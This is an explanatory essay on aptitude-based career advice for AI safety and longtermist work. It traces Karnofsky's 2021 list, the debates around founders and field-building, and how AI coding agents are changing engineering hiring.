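# Lists of Broad Aptitudes in AI Safety and Longtermist Career Advice

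## What is an aptitude list, and what problem was it meant to solve?

An aptitude list is a short inventory of the broad kinds of ability that career advisers consider useful for some purpose, such as running organisations, doing research or explaining ideas to the public. Such lists are common in advice to people who want to work on AI safety (the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing great harm) or, more generally, on the long-run future of humanity. The best known is in *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (Karnofsky, 4 June 2021), which sorts the useful work into nine aptitudes. Karnofsky suggested that people early in their careers ask which of these they could become good at, in addition to the more usual questions of which job to aim for and which problem to work on.

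### Who the advisers are

Most of this advice comes from effective altruism. *Frequent questions & honest objections*, a page on the movement's website, describes effective altruism as an ongoing project to find the best ways of helping others, using scientific evidence and careful reasoning, and to put the findings into practice. The name covers both a field of research and the people who act on it. Many of these people are also longtermists, who regard positively influencing the long-run future as a key moral priority or, in a stronger version of the view, *the* key priority. Longtermists tend to worry about events that could end human history or permanently spoil it, and many of them worry most about AI.

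80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people with aims like these. It is named after the length of a typical career, 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year over 40 years. Ben Todd and William MacAskill founded it in July 2011, according to the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, and called it High Impact Careers for the first year or so. In its early years it strongly emphasized "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. From around 2015 it shifted towards direct work, meaning jobs whose tasks serve the cause. By early 2026 it had advised more than 7,500 people one to one, and over 3,000 people had reported significantly changing their career plans because of it. It has ranked AI as the top problem since 2016. 80,000 Hours (2026) currently focuses on AI systems that seek power for themselves, extreme concentrations of human power, and biological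 threats that AI makes worse. It still describes itself as neutral between causes and says it would change course if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem.

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and then Open Philanthropy, where he was chief executive and later co-chief executive. Open Philanthropy has given away more than $4 billion so far, mostly from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and began funding AI safety in 2015. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By then Karnofsky had left for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He works there on the Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments about risks from the company's models, according to Harvard's affiliate profile, *Holden Karnofsky*. He is married to Anthropic's president, as he himself brought up in a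 July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

These advisers are not independent of one another. Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours's largest funder in 2021, and under its new name it still is. The best-known alternative to 80,000 Hours's approach to careers came from a man who helped run Open Philanthropy, and it reached much of its audience through 80,000 Hours's own podcast. The two sides disagree far more about how to organise the advice than about which work matters.

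### Aptitudes, paths, causes and roles

Karnofsky uses "aptitude" to mean a cluster of related skills that a person can build in many jobs and on many causes, including at organisations with no interest in effective altruism, and later apply to work they think is important. His examples include helping an organisation meet its objectives through good business practice, weighing claims against each other, and explaining existing ideas to people who do not yet accept them.

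A cause is a problem one might work on, such as AI safety or pandemic prevention. A role is the job a person does day to day, whatever problem their employer addresses. A path is a route to a particular endpoint, and it usually fixes the kind of role in advance, often the cause, and sometimes the organisation.

Someone who manages projects at an ordinary technology company therefore has a role but no longtermist cause, and may or may not be on a path. They are certainly building an aptitude. If they are good at keeping people on track and later move to an AI lab, Karnofsky expects them still to be good at it there. In 2021 he thought 80,000 Hours tended to emphasise paths. He noted that the jobs on his list overlapped heavily with those on theirs, but that he had organised them differently.

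In an August 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Karnofsky imagined two project managers to illustrate the difference between planning for a particular job and building an aptitude. One hopes to pick up skills that will lead to a project management job at an effective altruist organisation. The other has no plan and is just trying to get good at project management and see whether it suits them. Twenty years later, the effective altruist organisations turn out to need no project managers, but a job nobody foresaw, perhaps at an AI lab outside the movement, uses much the same skills and gives a valued employee a voice in important decisions. The first manager's plan has failed, while the second has been asking what Karnofsky considers the right question: "Am I good at this, or should I switch to another aptitude?"

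The example is somewhat unfair to the planner. If the organisations had been hiring, the planner would have looked far-sighted, and the planner could also apply for the unforeseen job with the same twenty years of experience. The real difference between the two is what they learn along the way. A mediocre project manager who is testing an aptitude has a reason to stop and try something else, while one with a fixed destination has a reason to keep going because the destination still looks attractive.

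Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, asked whether "aptitude" was just another name for career capital, 80,000 Hours' term for anything that puts a person in a better position to do good later, including skills, contacts, credibility and savings. Karnofsky agreed that an aptitude is one kind of career capital. But he argued that a young person can act on the question "Which aptitude should I build?", because it leads fairly directly to a type of job and a way of telling whether things are going well. Choosing between AI and biosecurity as causes does not settle what kind of job to take.

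Wiblin's more serious worry was that skills may not carry over between causes as freely as the definition implies, because years spent on AI, biosecurity or international relations give a person knowledge and contacts that employers in those fields look for. Karnofsky accepted this for some kinds of work. An AI policy adviser will eventually have to build up expertise on AI, although he thought a very junior adviser could find out whether the work suits them on almost any topic. He thought it much less true of many other jobs, and he believed newcomers to AI can get up to speed quickly. The value of the approach depends a good deal on who is right. If employers mainly want knowledge of the cause, building a general skill elsewhere is a slower preparation than it looks.

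### Why start from aptitudes?

Part of Karnofsky's case, as he told Wiblin and Harris, is that most people are wrong about where their career will be in ten years. Many of the good careers he had seen had changed direction chaotically. He made an exception for careers with a well-defined ladder, which people have to join early and where others give them plenty of help in judging their progress. In other careers, a plan that specifies the final job relies on a forecast that will probably be wrong.

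He had made a related argument to 80,000 Hours years before the list existed. He thought it was easier to change causes mid-career than to change the type of work one does. A great salesperson can move fairly easily to an organisation working on a different problem, but will find it much harder to become great at another skill. If so, it makes sense to choose the kind of work first and the cause later, which reverses the order many effective altruists would find natural.

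Longtermism was also a young idea in 2021, and few jobs served its goals directly. Finding an opening in a first-choice cause was therefore partly a matter of luck, and people could learn little about their abilities from a rejection. They had to guess which other job might eventually lead back to the one they wanted. An aptitude gives such people something definite to work on, since companies everywhere need managers, engineers and people who can write. Karnofsky hoped this would make it easier to start learning what sort of work is a good fit, though he didn't claim it would make the scarce jobs easier to get. He also wanted to offer a fallback to people who never reach direct work, and argued that someone who is successful in an unrelated job can still do a lot, for instance by donating, influencing the people around them and staying ready to switch.

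The point about scarcity is now out of date, at least for AI safety. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said that the field now had many jobs and that finding something to do was less of a problem than it used to be, though he guaranteed nobody a position. He named 39 projects he would like to see happen. He suggested that most people take a list of organisations, sort it mainly by number of openings, and look for one whose mission and people appeal to them. The field is still small, and 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people work on the risks of advanced AI. But people who can apply for AI safety jobs now have less need of a framework that appealed partly because it didn't depend on such jobs being available. Karnofsky still emphasises fit. When several options all look competitive, he advises choosing the one where a person expects to thrive, because past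 a certain point estimates of impact are too noisy to help.

The remaining argument, about feedback, seems to me the one that matters most now, and it is certainly the one he developed furthest.

 

Ordinary colleagues can judge a person's progress in an aptitude without sharing any of that person's unusual views about the far future. After a year in government, for example, peers and close connections can tell someone whether they are moving up at a good rate or stalling, and what others like or dislike about their work. Raises and promotions are further evidence, as is whether the person finds the work enjoyable and sustainable. By contrast, doing well in the first year of a twenty-year plan is little evidence of how the fifteenth year will go. Someone who succeeds at an AI organisation learns that the aptitude fits, but learns much less about whether AI was the right cause.

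Wiblin pressed Karnofsky on why an aptitude should be easier to judge than a path, and Karnofsky said he was not really sure why he thought so. He had imagined himself as a young person following a path or a cause, and noticed that he would struggle to learn from year to year what to do differently. This is a plausible intuition from someone who had run two organisations and occasionally took calls from people choosing jobs, but he offered no data on whether early success in an aptitude predicts later success.

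Karnofsky emphasizes fit because he believes that people in the same line of work differ very widely in how well they perform. Employers want incredible people far more than great ones, and great people far more than good ones. Choosing by cause or path instead would make sense only if a person could predict differences in impact between causes that were larger than the differences in how well they would perform. Karnofsky thinks this is usually impossible, or at best that the two are close.

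### The 2021 list

Karnofsky wrote for longtermists in particular because that was where he had done most of his recent thinking, and because he considered longtermism probably the most frustrating area in which to choose a career. His nine entries are:

- Organisation building, running and boosting
- Political and bureaucratic aptitudes
- Conceptual and empirical research on core longtermist topics
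- Communicator aptitudes
- Entrepreneur aptitude
- Community building
- Software engineering
- Information security
- Academia

The list ends with two more headings, "Other aptitudes" and "Hybrid aptitudes." Under the first, Karnofsky says only that he has almost certainly missed some. The second covers people who combine two or more of the nine and can therefore fill roles that no single aptitude would qualify them for.

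The nine entries are not all the same sort of thing. Information security and academia are close to being career paths, as Karnofsky acknowledges in the post. An academic has to pick a field early, earn a doctorate, publish and compete for a permanent position, so building the aptitude and following the path are nearly the same activity. In the interview he called the distinction between aptitudes and paths "somewhat of a fuzzy" one. Wiblin found it blurry even for organisation building, since a project manager who is doing well in the job would normally also be described as starting a career in project management. The research entry's name specifies a subject as well as a skill. It is probably best to treat the nine as starting points for the question "Could I become very good at this?" rather than as a clean division of the world of work.

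The post soon became standard reading, and *Intro to career choice* (Lizka, 2022), a reading list on the EA Forum, put it first. But Karnofsky had said that he had spent much less time on the subject than 80,000 Hours, and that people should consult several frameworks, including those that begin from causes or from rules of thumb such as "do work you can be great at", because any single one risks being too dogmatic for an individual case. He was nervous about giving career advice even to people he knew well, since an adviser can easily miss something important about a person's character or situation, and more nervous about publishing it for strangers. He closed by discouraging readers from making a radically different decision because of what they thought a particular person would want, and hoped that nobody would treat the post as an instruction.

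## What do the categories for organisations, government, founding and community building contain?

Karnofsky described each aptitude on the 2021 list using much the same format: a basic profile, examples of people who already had it, ways to try it out, and signs that a person is "on track". Most of the signs are forms of ordinary professional success, which suit people who run organisations or rise through a government department but suit founders less well. Karnofsky said he found it harder to define being on track for a community builder.

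### Organisation building, running and boosting

This aptitude consists of skills that could help almost any organisation with almost any objective. Karnofsky listed business operations and project management, people management, executive leadership, recruiting, fundraising and marketing, human resources, office management, events, administrative assistance, corporate communications, finance and accounting, and corporate law. He left out research jobs and roles specific to effective altruist organisations because he wanted skills that many other employers could use.

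A person can build these skills at nearly any organisation that needs them. Early work in one speciality often gives some exposure to others, though Karnofsky thought this less true of communications, finance and law. He was especially positive about joining a small, promising organisation that is growing, taking whatever job is open, and concentrating on helping the place succeed. Newcomers there often get to manage people and projects early. Management is also worth learning before one reaches AI safety, because the field does little to teach it. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety in 2026 and reported, in Kairos and Constellation's *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, that new managers typically get no training and learn by trial and error. (Kairos and Constellation both run programmes for people working in the field or hoping to enter it.)

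The test of whether someone is on track is how well they perform by generic standards, such as promotions and performance reviews. Karnofsky thought the best sign is that a person's closest colleagues would give them a glowing reference, provided the colleagues and the organisation are impressive. He thought that early in a career, performing well matters more than believing in the employer's mission, as long as the work is reasonably enjoyable and sustainable. The mission should matter more once a person knows what they are good at and has stopped improving quickly.

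One reader objected that most of the longtermists they knew with doctorates from top universities, or with medical degrees, regretted getting them. Karnofsky replied that he was not recommending prestigious credentials. For this aptitude, he had in mind things like promotions and good working relationships, which can be hard for an outsider to interpret.

A chief of staff is a good present-day example. In the summer of 2026, Matt Handzel did this job for Jeff Alstott, who was starting a new organisation. Recruiting was the largest part of the work and involved writing job descriptions, setting up the hiring system and approaching candidates. People can learn the skills well outside the field. Joseph De Wolk, for example, spent seven years at Tesla, left as a chief of staff, and now manages research programmes at Constellation.

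### Political and bureaucratic aptitudes

Someone with this aptitude rises to an influential post in a government or another large institution, such as the World Bank, and helps it make decisions that are good for the long-run future. Almost any career that leads to such a post could qualify, whether in the executive, the legislature or the courts. One of Karnofsky's examples was Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy who has written about the risks of new technology.

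Government work and organisation building may both involve days spent on budgets, staff and meetings, but they differ in whose goals the work serves. An operations director at an AI safety charity agrees with the charity's mission and helps to carry it out. A civil servant may join a department that gives little thought to the long-run future, hoping to make it a higher priority there through their own position or a network of influential people.

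Karnofsky's test is how quickly and impressively a career is advancing by the institution's own standards. Longtermism plays no part in it, because a ministry promotes people who do the work it values. An official who neglects that work to campaign about AI from the first week may never reach a post with any influence. Karnofsky thought that someone who advances steadily on any track has reasonably good odds of eventually reaching a relevant part of the institution. Another good sign is that a newcomer knows some more experienced people there well enough to get their honest opinion.

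He also thought that advancement in such places depends heavily on how long a person stays and how consistently they meet the institution's expectations, including unwritten ones. A talented person who burns out after four years loses most of what they were building. So he suggested first choosing an institution where a person could be fairly happy and motivated for a long time while "playing by the institution's rules". People late in their careers there can describe how long it takes to advance and what daily life is like along the way. After that, essentially any job there will do as a start. Law school or a policy degree sometimes helps, but a student can spend years on one without learning much about the career, so it may be better to try a junior role first.

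Karnofsky expected a crisis over AI to create openings that people already high up in government and AI companies could fill and a willing generalist could not. This is a reason to spend years working towards a senior position even if AI develops quickly. He was replying to the reader who had raised the point about doctorates, who also argued that much outstanding work comes from short, intense periods by people willing to drop everything. The reader cited early cryptocurrency trading and amateur forecasting during the pandemic, and Karnofsky accepted these examples.

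Karnofsky's test measures progress towards influence, but not what the person will do with it. Someone who spends twenty years meeting an institution's expectations may come to share its priorities, and would still look like a success by this test.

A job on the Alignment Project at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, fits the category today. The project pays for research on making AI systems follow human intent. It has announced its first 60 grants, and total support stands at £27 million, so an official who helps to run it can affect which research happens. Because the institute already exists to work on AI risks, the job is also partly organisation building. People may also rise to senior roles faster in bodies like this one. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes the institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the EU AI Office as small teams that need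 to grow rapidly.

In late 2025, MATS, a training programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed hiring managers and others. They said that many technically strong candidates for governance jobs lack policy context and direct experience of government. Two residents on the Kairos and Constellation programme have since organised an eight-day course in Washington for 15 technical people considering policy work. A course that short can give them contacts and policy vocabulary, but little direct experience of government.

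### Entrepreneurs, and whether they need conviction

Karnofsky's entrepreneur category covers people who found an organisation that works on a longtermist goal, build it up, and run it for at least some time. He had in mind someone who deliberately invests in hiring, management and culture so that the organisation could carry on without them, though an executive who joins later sometimes does most of this work. He was not thinking of people who start organisations mainly to gain independence for their own research.

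A founder has more duties than anyone can learn to do properly. Most have to be done "just well enough", usually with little guidance, to leave energy for the few that matter most. Karnofsky concluded that the best person to found an organisation is someone so sure it ought to exist that they can hardly imagine working on anything else. Such a person tends to have a clear goal, which helps with trade-offs, and to be willing to work long hours. Anyone without a burning desire to create a particular organisation, or at least a strong vision for one, should probably take a job and watch for a gap worth filling.

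He did encourage people to try an idea that greatly excited them, even a conventional technology start-up, because they would learn a lot. But he warned that a founder may not be able to leave responsibly for several years, and sometimes for more than ten. In the first couple of years, a founder is doing reasonably well if the finances are sound, there have been no clear disasters, and good people have joined. Beyond that, he thought judging an organisation's progress was mostly a matter of opinion.

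A commenter on the post found the advice about conviction plausible but hard to reconcile with the record of Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator that mostly starts charities in global health and animal welfare. Its charities seemed to have done better, and more consistently, than one would expect from Karnofsky's advice. The commenter suggested that the advice might not apply where a well-run programme provides good ideas, careful selection and training.

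Founders can join Charity Entrepreneurship without an idea. Samantha Kagel, who runs its parent organisation, Ambitious Impact, explained the method in Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026). Staff first research which interventions do the most good for the money, then recruit entrepreneurs and spend eight weeks trying them out with different ideas and co-founders. Roughly 85% of participants get funding for their first year, and about 25% of the organisations shut within two years, a figure Kagel thinks could be higher. One success is the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which works with governments in over 40 countries to reduce lead poisoning.

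It is less certain how many of the others are successes. Charity Entrepreneurship's *After launch how are CE charities progressing* (2023) classed 40% of the organisation's charities as matching the most cost-effective in their fields, 40% as being in a steady state below that level, and 20% as closed or at risk of closing. One reader called the success rates "implausibly good". Another pointed out that the measurement was partly circular, since an incubator that picks an idea based on its own research will tend to rate the resulting charity highly. The staff accepted the concern and said that outside evaluation was the remedy. In *AIM*, a page for donors, Giving What We Can said it knew of no impact-focused evaluator that had yet assessed the programme directly, although some had backed individual charities.

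Even after a heavy discount, many people have founded working charities around ideas that someone else chose. That is fairly strong evidence against requiring a burning desire to create one particular organisation. It is weaker evidence against Karnofsky's view of founders' temperament, because Kagel looks for grit, "irrepressibility" and a dogged focus on impact, and cares less about credentials. Karnofsky also wanted founders to have conviction partly because they would lack guidance, and Kagel's programme provides much of that guidance.

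Kagel also judges failure differently from Karnofsky. She considers the real failures to be organisations that have middling impact for too long. Such an organisation could be solvent, well staffed and free of disasters, and would pass Karnofsky's early test.

Results from global health may not carry over to AI safety. The same commenter had hopes for the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, which tried to do something similar for the long-run future from April 2020 to May 2021. Its three organisers, Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan, wrote about it on the EA Forum. More than 250 people who considered themselves current or potential longtermist entrepreneurs answered a survey, but fewer than 25 had a strong record in both longtermism and entrepreneurship. Ten people joined a part-time fellowship, and three groups received funding offers. Only one participant had accepted at the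 time of writing, and the organisers expected the other offers to lapse.

The organisers also tried matching founders to 15 existing ideas. About a quarter of the 50 people they approached applied to lead a project, which suggests that founders will take on other people's ideas in this area as well. The difficulty was that hardly any of the ideas turned out to be clearly good and ready to start, and only one got as far as an assessment of candidates. The project closed mainly because its staff left for other things, so its short life is weak evidence about whether incubation could work. But it had far fewer researched interventions to offer founders than Charity Entrepreneurship does.

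Several incubators have since opened specifically for AI safety. Catalyze Impact's *Catalyze is hiring*, from autumn 2025, reports that a pilot programme drew over 200 applicants and incubated 11 organisations. Participants said the programme had either made their organisation possible or sped up their progress, by 11 months on average. Founders need not arrive with a settled plan, because Catalyze helps them decide what their organisation should do. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, says in *Incubator Week* that founders should bring knowledge of both AI safety and a relevant field, so that they can work through a problem quickly and find the right intervention.

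Seldon Labs, a for-profit accelerator for AI security companies, reports that the companies in its first batch raised more than $10 million in total. When a commenter asked how much of their success was due to the accelerator, co-founder Esben Kran said it had directly invested at least $565,000 and blocked an investor he considered predatory. He conceded that it had less influence on the companies' strategy, because the founders had strong and, he thought, usually good opinions. These founders seem similar to the people Karnofsky described. Neither incubator has shown that its organisations reduce the risk from AI, and the amount of money they raise is a poor measure of whether they do.

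One current option for founders is Constellation's Founders Residency, a six-month programme in Berkeley with room for three to six founding teams. It takes no equity. Applications for the January 2027 cohort have closed.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, thinks too few people become founders. Kidd (2025) argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that the field gives researchers more status, often better pay, and easier access to the offices where advisers and funders work. A capable person therefore does better by becoming a researcher, even when a new organisation would let many others contribute. He also suspected that people who worry about AI catastrophe tend to be sceptical and risk-averse, which founders usually are not. He wanted career advisers to treat founding as a first-class path, and acknowledged that he has an obvious conflict of interest as a founder himself. He told the podcaster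 Haimes that founders have no equivalent of the standard route academia provides for aspiring researchers. He thinks founders most need references from people whom funders trust.

The most substantial reply to Kidd's post came from a commenter with long experience of selecting grants, who agreed that more people should found organisations but thought Kidd's arguments weak. The commenter argued that an AI safety charity depends heavily on whether its founder understands the problem, because it has no customers to show it fairly soon that its product is useless. Founders should therefore prove their understanding by writing and publishing, or by working for a substantial time with a mentor who had done so. Otherwise, the commenter thought, young people told to found something in AI safety would mostly end up selling vaguely safety-related training environments to the big AI companies. Kidd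 answered that he knew of only two such start-ups that had come out of AI safety, against about 150 organisations that promote it. The commenter expected many more within a year or two, and offered to have a panel judge some of Kidd's favourite examples in five years.

This requirement differs from Karnofsky's and is probably better, because a person can feel a burning desire to start an organisation that should not exist. Charity Entrepreneurship does not need to rely on founders to judge what to work on because its researchers do that. In AI safety, people still disagree about which projects help at all, so much of that judgement has to come from the founder or someone close to them.

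### From community building to field-building

A community builder brings together people with shared interests and goals, so that they become more committed and have more opportunities to act. The work includes introducing people to each other, running meetups and conferences, recruiting, and helping newcomers find things to read. Karnofsky's examples in 2021 were mostly people who organised effective altruism groups and events. He suggested that people start in their free time with a community they already belong to, then seek funding to do the work full-time if the group begins to thrive.

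As a rough guide, he said that a group that meets regularly should have a double-digit number of regular attendees and a handful of highly promising people within one to three years, whether the organiser works on it full-time or part-time. By "promising" he meant likely to devote much of their career to longtermist work and likely to succeed at it. An organiser can count attendance within a month, but it takes years to find out whether those people were as promising as they seemed. He would judge someone who runs one-off events by whether people come back and recommend the events to others.

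Much of this work in AI safety is now called field-building, and its main aim is to get capable people into useful jobs. University groups remain an important part of it, but the 27 people on the 2026 residency were also running a workshop for experienced professionals considering a career switch, building a directory where employers could search for candidates from many training programmes, and bringing 40 leading competitive debaters to a weekend on AI safety. BlueDot Impact says it has trained over 10,000 people since 2022. At that scale, double-digit attendance is no longer much of a test, so a programme has to find out where its participants go afterwards.

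Field-building determines who enters the field, what they learn and where they go next, so doing it well requires a view of what the field lacks. It is easy to confuse with operations because both involve a lot of organising. Operations covers the contracts, payroll, hiring systems and office space that keep an organisation working. A competent accountant can do the books of an AI safety charity while knowing almost nothing about AI.

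Many jobs combine operations and field-building. In 2025 Catalyze Impact advertised for someone to lead its incubation programmes, at a salary of roughly $75,000 to $150,000. This person would handle the logistics of bringing participants from several countries and manage contractors, which is operations work. They would also help choose the founders, measure whether their organisations got funding and had any impact, and redesign the programme based on the results, which is field-building.

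Field-builders also disagree about what a good participant looks like. The commenter who criticised Kidd's post said that the median MATS participant had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that by the end of a programme half of them could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disagreed. MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and he said that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all risen. He agreed that participants now spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy, but considered this an improvement. The commenter replied that extra skill at machine learning counted for little.

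## What do the categories for research, communication, software, security and academia contain?

### Research on core longtermist questions

The third aptitude on Karnofsky's list, "conceptual and empirical research on core longtermist topics", includes tasks such as working out whether and how AI might threaten human survival, estimating when AI will transform the world, deciding which causes deserve the most effort, and choosing between possible grants. Some of this work is close to philosophy and some is closer to economics. Some researchers come up with new hypotheses, while others compare existing ones. They all aim to reach correct conclusions on questions that affect what people should do. Communicating other people's conclusions is a different aptitude, though the same person is often good at both. Karnofsky therefore counted the people who work out what 80,000 Hours should recommend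 as researchers, but not those who work out how to present those recommendations.

He thought of grantmaking as research too, and it remains a good example of a job in this category. Someone who assesses applications to Coefficient Giving's fund for work on transformative AI has to judge which projects would help. *AI security*, a 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, describes such jobs as hard to fill. Applicants need to understand the issues but don't need grantmaking experience.

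Karnofsky considered this one of the hardest aptitudes to succeed at because it demands so much self-direction. People can build parts of it through academic study, or in jobs that consist largely of difficult judgement calls, such as predicting markets for an investment firm. He thought they could also try it in their own time by picking a question, going deep enough to form a view based on their own reasoning, writing it up so that readers can follow the reasoning, and discussing it with them. Even a question that sounds straightforward, such as how likely a nuclear winter is this century, soon turns into several others, including how likely a nuclear war is and how much particulate matter a typical bomb would throw into the air. A researcher has to deal with these pragmatically while keeping the original question in mind, although Karnofsky allowed that switching to a narrower one could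 make the work more manageable. He did not think newcomers should worry much about being original, because writing out even a widely accepted view in detail tends to reveal points of confusion.

He suggested four milestones:

- The person is managing to set aside time for the work and is producing something. Karnofsky expected many people to find this the hardest.
- In their own judgement, they have made several points about crucial longtermist topics that are new, valid and of some importance.
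- They have had enough feedback to think that at least several other people agree. These should be people whose judgement they respect and who have thought seriously about the topic.
- They are getting to know others with the same interests, in ways that seem likely to lead to funding or a job.

Karnofsky's "very rough" guess was that someone extremely well suited to the work would reach most of these in a year of full-time effort, or in two to three years at one day a week. The part-time route adds up to only five to seven months of full-time work, which he explained by saying that ideas keep developing in the background. He counted from when a person first sets aside time to try, so the total includes any months spent failing to write anything.

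This is a weaker test than the ones for running organisations or rising in government, where ordinary colleagues do the judging. The judges are mostly other people interested in longtermist topics, the person being judged decides whose opinion to respect, and the second milestone depends entirely on that person's own opinion. People who share a mistaken assumption will tend to praise work that relies on it. Karnofsky allowed that a researcher might be on track even if the leading organisations seemed uninterested or defensive, as long as others had noticed and were offering help. That is fair to genuine dissidents, but a crank with a small following could make the same claim. His suggestion that people practise by making public forecasts partly addresses the problem, because forecasts turn out right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks of the forecaster, but many of the questions that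 matter most to longtermists will not resolve for decades.

### Communicators

A communicator gets well-founded ideas across to a particular audience, which might be the general public or a few dozen officials. Karnofsky's examples included podcasters, writers of popular books about AI, and journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. He also included think tank staff whose main job is to put ideas in terms that policymakers will find compelling.

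He advised people to start by choosing an audience they understand and communicate with better than most longtermists do. They can then take almost any job that involves communicating with that audience and getting regular feedback from it, even if the job has nothing to do with the long-run future. Most jobs in journalism and many in public relations would work for someone who wants to reach the general public.

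Communicators can learn the topic second because the skill is mainly knowing the audience. A reporter who has written for ordinary readers for years has a good idea of what they believe and where they lose interest, and can learn about AI risk from the many people who study it. Someone who knows the arguments thoroughly but has only explained them to people who already agree still has to learn how a general audience thinks, which is harder. Karnofsky did say that communicators would need to understand the ideas at some point.

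Karnofsky's test for communicators is how successful a person is by the standards of whatever communications career they are in. He also considered building a following independently, for instance with a blog or a podcast, a clear sign of promise. He thought people could get a pretty good idea of how they were doing within two to three years. Like the test for officials, this one leaves out something important, which is whether the person's ideas are well founded. His definition of a communicator includes that requirement, but the test measures only whether people listen, and a writer can build a large audience while being wrong about a great deal.

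AI has also dated his expectation that some of the people with the greatest potential would be those who find it relatively easy to create large amounts of content. It has made that easy for everyone. *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, part of 80,000 Hours' current career guide, suggests that producing content may become less valuable, while deciding what to produce and earning an audience's trust may become more valuable. If so, a modest number of loyal readers is better evidence of this aptitude than a long list of posts.

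A present-day example is a policy adviser with a technical background, who might work at a think tank like the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. According to 80,000 Hours, people who shape AI rules often lack deep security expertise, and someone who can translate between AI systems and the legal mechanisms meant to govern them is rare and valuable. The adviser would have to know the subject unusually well for a communicator, because a technical mistake in a rule about verifying compliance could have serious consequences.

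### Software engineering

In 2021 Karnofsky thought AI labs needed software engineers, in some cases to work directly on research into making AI systems safe. He thought other organisations that do a lot of analysis, perhaps in politics or pandemic preparedness, might need them too, and that engineers earned enough to be useful donors. He was more cautious about engineers building large AI systems. He thought this work could be good, "at least arguably", if the lab prioritised reducing risk over its other goals. His list has no separate entry for technical alignment research, so many of the people who run experiments on AI models fall into the software category.

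Beginners could follow a well-established route into software work by attending a coding boot camp and then taking almost any software job, preferably with talented colleagues. Karnofsky thought a job at DeepMind or OpenAI probably required being in the top few per cent of people at the boot camp. The test for being on track was the same as for people who run organisations.

In the same year Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic, argued that AI safety was short of engineers in particular. He thought that some of the problems people feared in future systems might already be present in language models like GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, and that researchers could now run experiments on them. But the experiments required custom software, sometimes running to millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had developed the skills to write it. Jones said that Anthropic had no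 hard distinction between researchers and engineers, and pointed out that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were both engineers. He encouraged readers to apply right away if they could write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine-learning library with a few weeks' work, and also had well-thought-out views on AI and the future.

Engineers at the leading labs now write much less of their code. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, had written no code himself for more than two months. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its production software, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The State of AI, which took these figures from a company report, stressed that they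 describe code and not staff. Anthropic has also found that people in every major occupation succeed at coding tasks with its tool nearly as often as software engineers do. Jones's test was sensible in 2021, but passing it today may mainly show that someone can use an AI agent.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI has affected hiring at the company, using employment records, candidate scorecards and 17 interviews. The junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the junior share of all staff in technical departments fell from 21% to 14%. In April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

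Anthropic tripled in size over a year and still hires more technical staff than before, so these figures do not mean that it needs fewer engineers. If the technical departments grew as fast as the rest of the company, they now employ about twice as many junior people, despite the smaller share. But most of the new demand is for people with experience. Hiring managers increasingly look for judgement and the ability to work without supervision, and give less weight to knowledge of a technical speciality. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes an interview in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company was hiring more people with a lot of experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before".

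Engineers' own work has changed too, and now includes a lot of management. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights the study's estimate that an engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read everything the agents produce in a week, which has only 168 hours. So engineers write specifications for groups of agents, have one agent check another's output, and give agents performance reviews. The infrastructure team does the most of this work, spending 29% of its time on it.

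The study calls for some caution because Anthropic sells the agents in question. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, notes that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing as the company prepared to list on the stock market. The study also covers the whole company, and Anthropic's safety teams may hire differently.

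Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that junior jobs are harder to get, but it doesn't support the idea that AI is making engineers redundant. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, examined several rounds of layoffs that company heads or the press had blamed on AI, and found other explanations in every case. New York State asks companies to declare whether AI is a reason for a mass layoff. By late May 2026 only one had said it was, and that company accounted for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off. Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it to users. They argue that AI speeds up the second stage, and that better models alone will not automate the other two. They also accept that AI affects employment more through slower hiring than through dismissals, which would be expected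 to hurt beginners most. US job advertisements for software developers have recovered somewhat since 2025, but Indeed Hiring Lab found that in June 2026 they were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, while advertisements for all jobs were roughly at theirs.

Ten years ago, 80,000 Hours told many people to learn to code, but it now considers the question "much more ambiguous". It still recommends machine-learning engineering, arguing that many promising ideas in AI safety lack engineers to carry them out and that the parts of the work only humans can do are becoming more valuable. This recommendation is consistent with the hiring figures if the shortage is mostly of experienced people. An engineer with ten years' experience is probably a stronger candidate for a safety job now than in 2021.

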